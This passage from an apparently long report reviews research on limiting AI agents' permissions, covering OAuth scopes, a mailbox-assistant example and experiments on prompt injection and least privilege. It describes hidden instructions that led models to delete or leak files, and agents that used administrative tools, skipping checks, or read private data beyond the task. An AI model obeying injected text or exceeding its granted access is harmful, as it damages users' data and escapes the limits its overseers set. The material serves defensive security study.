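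The same idea works for mail. An employee could set a rule that forwards messages from suppliers to the agent's own mailbox. One participant in the OAuthHub survey similarly suggested giving Uber access to a folder of travel mail but not the whole mailbox. In the worked example, $100,000 of the possible loss came from accounts that accept a login link sent to the employee. The agent can't use those links if the rule doesn't forward them, which removes that part of the loss.

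A separate account takes someone time to manage. The agent can't see an old thread until the employee forwards it, and its replies come from an unfamiliar address. Shared items also accumulate, so an account that began with access to one folder may have access to 50 after two years. Unlike a filter, though, a separate account works with almost any agent on the market, and it limits what both a hijacked model and a thief who breaks into the account can reach.

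### When no grant is the smallest

A service may offer many scopes and still have no narrowest grant for a job. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* examines this using the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish what each permission allows. Let M(s) be the set of operations that scope s authorises. A grant F of one or more scopes then authorises

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), taken over every scope s in F

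The grant is sufficient for a task T if T ⊆ A(F). It is smaller than another grant G if A(G) contains everything in A(F) and more. The formula resembles the earlier one for direct reach, but it counts only operations, so reading one file and reading every file count as the same.

A task has no single smallest grant when two grants are each enough for it, each allows something the other doesn't, and no third sufficient grant fits inside both. On Microsoft Graph, the interface through which apps reach Microsoft 365 data, this happened for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks, depending on the type of permission. On Google, it happened for 3.2% of tasks built around a single type of resource. The study generated these tasks from groupings in the tables, such as all the operations on one resource, so working agents may encounter the problem more or less often.

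One task is to read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large sets of data. Two scopes allow it:

| | bigquery | cloud-platform.read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

The study counts 61 changes under a "read-only" scope because it classifies operations by web request type and name. An administrator who fears that an agent will damage data has reason to choose the second scope. One who fears a leak would probably choose the first, because it reaches fewer services, but the counts don't show where the sensitive data is. If it is all in BigQuery, the first scope may protect little of it.

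Microsoft's risk ratings give limited help with such choices. They run from 1 to 4, and in the two larger groups of permissions, both grants had the same rating in 67% and 74% of the competing pairs. In one pair, both had the highest rating although one allowed 355 operations and the other 11. Microsoft could remove many of these choices by adding permissions that each cover only what two competing grants have in common.

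In the study, six frontier models also chose among grants. When the models saw only the permissions' names and every option was minimal, they picked the one with the fewest operations 55% of the time. Showing them how many operations each option allowed raised this to 80%. Three of the models then chose the narrowest option at least 96% of the time, while the other three did so 53% to 77% of the time.

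A further test included some grants that were larger than necessary. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of the study's risk measures and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number of changes, the services reached and whether the grant included administrative powers. A model can therefore choose a minimal grant 99% of the time and still request far more access than it needs. The models chose from a list, so the test doesn't show what they would request on their own.

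An agent's access can grow step by step, as it does under MCP's step-up authorization. In 23,448 simulated Google workflows, choosing the narrowest grant at each step gave the smallest possible grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. The overlaps that MiniScope resolves by looking at a whole plan seem to matter little within a single Google service. The choice at each step matters more, and the study recommends showing whoever approves a grant the alternatives and what each one gives access to.

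### Deciding what to grant the mailbox assistant

Someone connecting an agent can decide five things in turn: whose account it uses, which items it can open, what it can do with them, how it can send data out, and how long the access lasts. The account comes first because it limits the other four. The employee's assistant summarises threads, clears out newsletters and writes to customers.

The assistant has to see the employee's own threads, and a separate mailbox would mean forwarding nearly everything, so it is better to use the employee's account with delegated permissions. An agent that only answers supplier invoices should have its own mailbox.

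Outlook's scopes can exclude whole categories of data, but they can't select individual threads. None of the three jobs needs the shared mailboxes, the contacts or the company directory, so the administrator removes those permissions. If the company runs a filtering proxy, the administrator also sets it to withhold login links and stored passwords at this stage.

The assistant needs only Mail.ReadWrite for its actions, so the administrator leaves out Mail.Send. The assistant can read threads, delete newsletters and draft Wednesday's message to the customer, which the employee then sends.

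To block the other ways data could leak, the administrator withholds access to mailbox settings and makes sure the assistant can't open web pages or load outside images in the same session. A second assistant without access to the mailbox can do any web research the employee needs.

With the figures from the worked example, someone who stole this token could cause a loss of up to $200,000, compared with $550,000 under the full grant. A hidden instruction could cost up to $10,000 through changed or deleted messages. Whether the administrator can grant exactly this list depends on ChatGPT's settings.

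The duration of access is the hardest part of a permission to set in advance. GitHub asks for an expiry date when a user creates a token, but Microsoft's consent screen grants lasting access along with the other permissions. The employee or the administrator has to end that access, on a date they choose at the start or after a fixed period without use. They should remove the app in Microsoft's settings as well as in ChatGPT, because disconnecting an agent on its vendor's side doesn't always cancel the token.

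## Experiments on what narrower access prevents and what it costs

An agent without permission to send mail can't send any, but experiments can show how often the missing permission makes a difference, whether agents would have held back anyway, and how much useful work the restriction stops. These effects are harder to measure because models behave differently from one run to the next. If an assistant follows a hidden instruction to delete a file when it has broad access but leaves the file alone when it has narrow access, the restriction may have protected the file, or the model may have ignored the instruction the second time.

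### One request under broad and narrow credentials

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, removed this uncertainty by testing the same model request under different credentials. A model works on a task until it has read text containing a hidden instruction, then chooses its next request. The test software saves that request and submits it under a broad credential and three narrow ones, restoring the files and accounts to the same state each time.

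The method separates two events. For a request q, a task t and a credential with policy p:

C(q, t) = 1 if q is outside what the task authorises, and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the service carries out q under p, and 0 otherwise

Hagverdiyev distinguishes model compromise (C) from harmful execution (H). In one run, the user asked the model Gemma 3 4B to summarise report.txt without changing any file. The retrieved text contained an instruction to delete the file, and the model issued a delete request, so C is 1 under every credential. With the broad credential, the service deleted the file, so H is 1. The narrow credentials only allowed reading report.txt, so the service refused the request and H is 0.

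The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The hidden instructions told the models to destroy data, disclose it, cause an outside effect such as sending mail, or gain more authority. Five small models that run on an ordinary computer attempted each scenario ten times.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Carried out with broad access | Share of all valid decisions | Carried out with narrow access |
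|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |

About a fifth of the requests outside the task failed even with broad access. One model, for example, requested a calendar that didn't exist. Of the 2,054 harmful actions the models attempted, narrow access therefore prevented only the 1,649 that would otherwise have succeeded.

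The zeros are expected from a service that enforces its permissions correctly, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. They also depend on researchers having written the right permissions for every task, down to the individual file or mailbox. In another run, the user asked for a summary of inventory.csv, and the hidden text contained a request for payroll.csv. The narrow credentials blocked that request because they only allowed access to inventory.csv. If the service's only read permission had covered all files, as Gmail's does for messages, the model could have read payroll.csv.

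The experiment also wasn't designed to catch misuse within the permitted scope. In an earlier pilot, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice, and the narrow credential allowed the second payment because it was on the permitted list. An agent could also copy private text from a permitted file into an answer that the wrong person reads.

One of the narrow credentials also guarded against theft, because it worked only with a private key held by the agent's software. In a separate check, the service rejected a stolen copy presented without the key. The key made no difference to the frozen requests, since a hijacked agent still has it.

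Hagverdiyev then ran a small test on six AgentDojo tasks with Llama 3.2 3B. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with broad access and in none of 24 with narrow access. Under attack, the agent completed its intended task in five runs with broad access and six with narrow access. Even without an attack, it completed only nine of 24 runs with either kind of access, so the test is weak evidence of how much the restriction would hinder a competent agent.

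The main experiment also provides little evidence about stronger models. When Hagverdiyev tried the same scenarios on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, neither made a request outside the task in 253 and 234 valid decisions, respectively, so the permissions had nothing to block. However, these attacks were simple, and PromptArmor's more realistic ones succeeded against several leading models.

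### Requests that the agent never made

An attack test can only count the harmful requests a model makes. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this limitation by sending requests directly to the software that decides what an agent may do. For each of 97 AgentDojo tasks, they generate both necessary and unnecessary requests, then record which ones the software would allow at each point in the task.

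In one task, the agent has to update a standing order because the rent has gone up. An attacker wants to use the same tool to redirect a different standing order. A rule that names only the tool has to allow both changes or neither, even if the agent never attempts the attacker's change.

The researchers give each unneeded call c a weight w(c) for the harm it could do, from 1 for a harmless lookup to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score is

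leakage = Σ w(c) for the unneeded calls allowed / Σ w(c) for all unneeded calls tried

Suppose the only unneeded calls are a balance check, with weight 1, and a payment to an attacker, with weight 27. Software that blocks the balance check and allows the payment has a leakage of 27/28, or 96%. Software that blocks the payment and allows the balance check has a leakage of 1/28, or 4%.

The researchers scored five defences, including Progent and Claude Code's auto mode. Leakage under two of them differed by less than one percentage point, but agents finished 37 percentage points more of their tasks under the one with slightly less leakage. How much narrow access reduces task completion therefore depends heavily on how well the software identifies what a task needs.

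### Whether agents hold back

Broad access would matter less if agents used only what each task required. An administrator could then approve everything and tell the agent to be careful.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* tested this restraint in the 544 scenarios mentioned earlier. Each scenario offers six tools that can each do the job, three ordinary and three with more power than necessary. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as "service unavailable", and a second call succeeds, so an agent that tries again never needs a powerful tool. The main measure is how often an agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

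Errors made the models much more likely to use powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. In 13 more, it switched to one after a single tool failed, and in another 35, it switched after two tools failed. In one example, a small Qwen model was asked to enrol a student in a biology course. When the normal enrolment service was briefly unavailable, the model forced the enrolment through an administrative tool that skips the university's checks.

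General safety training didn't stop agents from using powerful tools unnecessarily. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% of scenarios.

Telling the agent how powerful each tool is would be much cheaper than retraining it. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", or an instruction to follow least privilege, or both. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, the model on which labels had the largest effect:

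| What the model received | Powerful tool before trying all the others | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the first figure but mostly delayed the model's switch to a powerful tool. In a scenario about publishing an article, the model with no guidance tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools once each before switching to the same powerful tool. It retried the first tool only when it had both the labels and the instruction, and the retry worked.

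A control condition replaced the privilege labels with each tool's response time. This didn't reduce any model's use of powerful tools, so the models were responding to the content of the privilege labels. But the labels in the main test always distinguished ordinary tools from powerful ones, which labels written by many different vendors may not do.

The guidance worked better for some models than for others. With both kinds of guidance, GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool in only 2.4% of scenarios. But five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of scenarios without a powerful tool, even under the best condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used powerful tools under any condition, but without guidance it finished only 19.9% of scenarios, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem. The test counts this as a failure, though many users would prefer it to a forced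 database change.

OverAct, the test of agents with access to private data, measured whether they read only what a request required. For example, an agent asked for a bank balance needs one tool but may also fetch the transaction history and card details. Across 720 requests, Zhang and colleagues divided the number of tools each model called by the number it needed. The average ratio ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The ratio was close to 1 for precise requests and averaged 2.7 for vague ones.

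Most of the extra reading had little value to users. Human reviewers judged 71% of 340 extra calls unwanted and 12% wanted. Even for vague requests, which give an agent more reason to guess what the user will ask next, they judged only 16% wanted.

Telling the models to access as little as possible reduced the average ratio from about 1.7 to 1.18, but the models then called only 86% of the tools they needed. Giving them the exact list of tools for the request brought the ratio to 0.96, and they called 95% of the needed tools. When the list included extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to how many there were. Such a list gave much less protection, but it is the kind most administrators can realistically write.

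In a separate test on the less precise requests, requiring models to give a reason for each planned call increased the amount of private data they accessed unnecessarily by 9%. When they also had to remove the calls they couldn't justify, that amount fell to 43% below the original level, but the share of needed tools they called dropped from 94% to 89%.

None of these experiments included an attacker, whose hidden instructions may override the ones the model was given. The results therefore support using instructions to prevent routine overreach, where the model has no reason to disobey, but not to replace an enforced limit. They also support making that limit tight, because agents tend to use whatever access it allows. Parkinson and colleagues similarly describe labels as a complement to enforcement, although they haven't tested the two together.

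### Incidents that companies report

Laboratory results would be more convincing if companies that gave AI systems narrower access also had fewer or smaller incidents. Teleport (2026), which sells access-control software for computer infrastructure, commissioned a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Organisations that gave AI systems too much access reported an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that limited AI systems to what each task needed.

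The survey covers much more than agents connected to mail or files. Its definition of AI in infrastructure includes compliance automation and communication between machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. It also defines incidents loosely. In *2026 Research*, Teleport's own summary, Pitts (2026) reports that 35% of respondents had a confirmed AI-related incident and another 24% only suspected one. The survey counts organisations with incidents but doesn't measure how much each organisation lost, so it can't test whether narrow access makes incidents smaller.

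The low-incident group is also small. Teleport reports that 70% of respondents gave AI more access than a person in the same role would have. If those respondents are the over-privileged group, the other group contains about 60 organisations, and about ten of them had an incident.

In a larger survey, companies with broad access would still differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose 100 companies use AI heavily and 100 use it lightly. Heavy users have an 80% chance of an incident and light users 10%, whatever access they grant. If 90 of the heavy users and 10 of the light users grant broad access, 73% of the companies with broad access have an incident, compared with 17% of those with narrow access. These invented figures are close to Teleport's result, although access has no effect on incidents in this example.

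Another Teleport finding makes this explanation plausible. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Confidence is unlikely to cause incidents by itself, and Pitts suggests that confident organisations have deployed more complex agents. They may well have granted more access too. Hindsight could also widen the gap, because a security leader who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to conclude that the AI had too much access.

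A theft of customers' tokens from a vendor comes closer to an experiment, because the same thief uses many tokens within a few days. If the victims published each token's permissions and what the thief took with it, researchers could compare the losses from broad and narrow tokens.

### Refused requests, delays and unfinished tasks

Surapani and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least privilege for agents, and want studies to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Hagverdiyev's narrow credentials blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests in the attacked runs, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had defined what was permitted. Wrongful refusals and the other drawbacks appear when software has to work out what a task needs.

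In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026), who works for the security company Silverfort, tested a system in which a model reads the user's request and writes a plan before the agent starts. The plan can list the tools the agent may use, limit their arguments and fix their order. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan. Shavit applied these checks to recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

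In the table, an attack counts as successful if the checks miss its first step that changes something or could send data out. The last column counts ordinary tasks in which the code blocked at least one call.

| What the code checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 31.1% |
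| Tools and arguments, except when reading the user's own data | 4.3% | 8.8% |

The list of tools gave most of the protection. Checking the order prevented a few more attacks but almost doubled the number of ordinary tasks blocked. The strictest version also flagged less serious problems for review and interfered with 40% of ordinary tasks in total.

Letting the agent read the user's own data freely halved the number of blocked tasks without letting any more attacks through. This supports the argument that limits on sending data out deserve more attention than limits on reading it. The tool for opening web pages still had to be restricted, because exempting it too raised successful attacks from 2.0% to 5.8% under the strictest version. The result applies only to hijacked agents, not to stolen tokens.

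These figures probably overstate both the protection and the loss of useful work, because a live agent might respond to a refusal by finding another way to carry out the attack or finish its ordinary task. AgentDojo's published live runs include a simpler defence, in which a model picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. This defence reduced the attack success rate to 6.5%, and the agent finished 69.7% of its ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 67.1% it finished with no defence. The same attack failed in all 20 runs when Shavit tried it on a newer agent, GPT-5.2. For an agent like that, the checks could still block useful work while preventing few attacks of this kind.

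*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared limiting agents' permissions by role with limiting them by task, using an invented company with six departments. Removing the permissions that a department never needs cut the agents' access by 27.9%, weighted by how risky each permission was. Adding a model that chose permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, but this figure also counts permissions that the model removed by mistake.

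The small model that Noyan trained to grant permissions withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary. No setting of either model met both conditions.

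Noyan also tested a ban on risky combinations of permissions, without the model that chooses permissions for each task. In three departments, the ban removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access and blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. The company's 15 permissions were coarse, so banning a combination of two blocked many harmless tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans need finer permissions and have to work while the agent runs.

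Some refusals come from poor configuration, not from how strict the limit is. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a system for controlling powerful agents wrongly refused six of 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). Its policy allowed agents to write in a shared workspace and a temporary folder, but the isolated environment they ran in allowed writing only in the current session's folder. Anyone who narrows access in two places, such as a service's scopes and an AI vendor's settings, can create the same mismatch.

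The checks themselves add little delay. In Hagverdiyev's test, a request took about two milliseconds with either a broad or a simple narrow credential, and 14 to 24 milliseconds when a separate program made the decision. Shavit's code checked a call in a few millionths of a second. The steps that used a model were slower. Writing the plan took about 3.6 seconds per task, and having a second model review a flagged call took about as long. That review let through about a quarter of the ordinary calls that the code had wrongly flagged.

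An agent that needs a person's approval has to wait for it, and the person may take far longer than any of these checks. None of these experiments measured that wait. In their work on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues propose a study comparing separate prompts with a single, explained request for several permissions. It would record how long people take to decide and how often they approve a malicious request.
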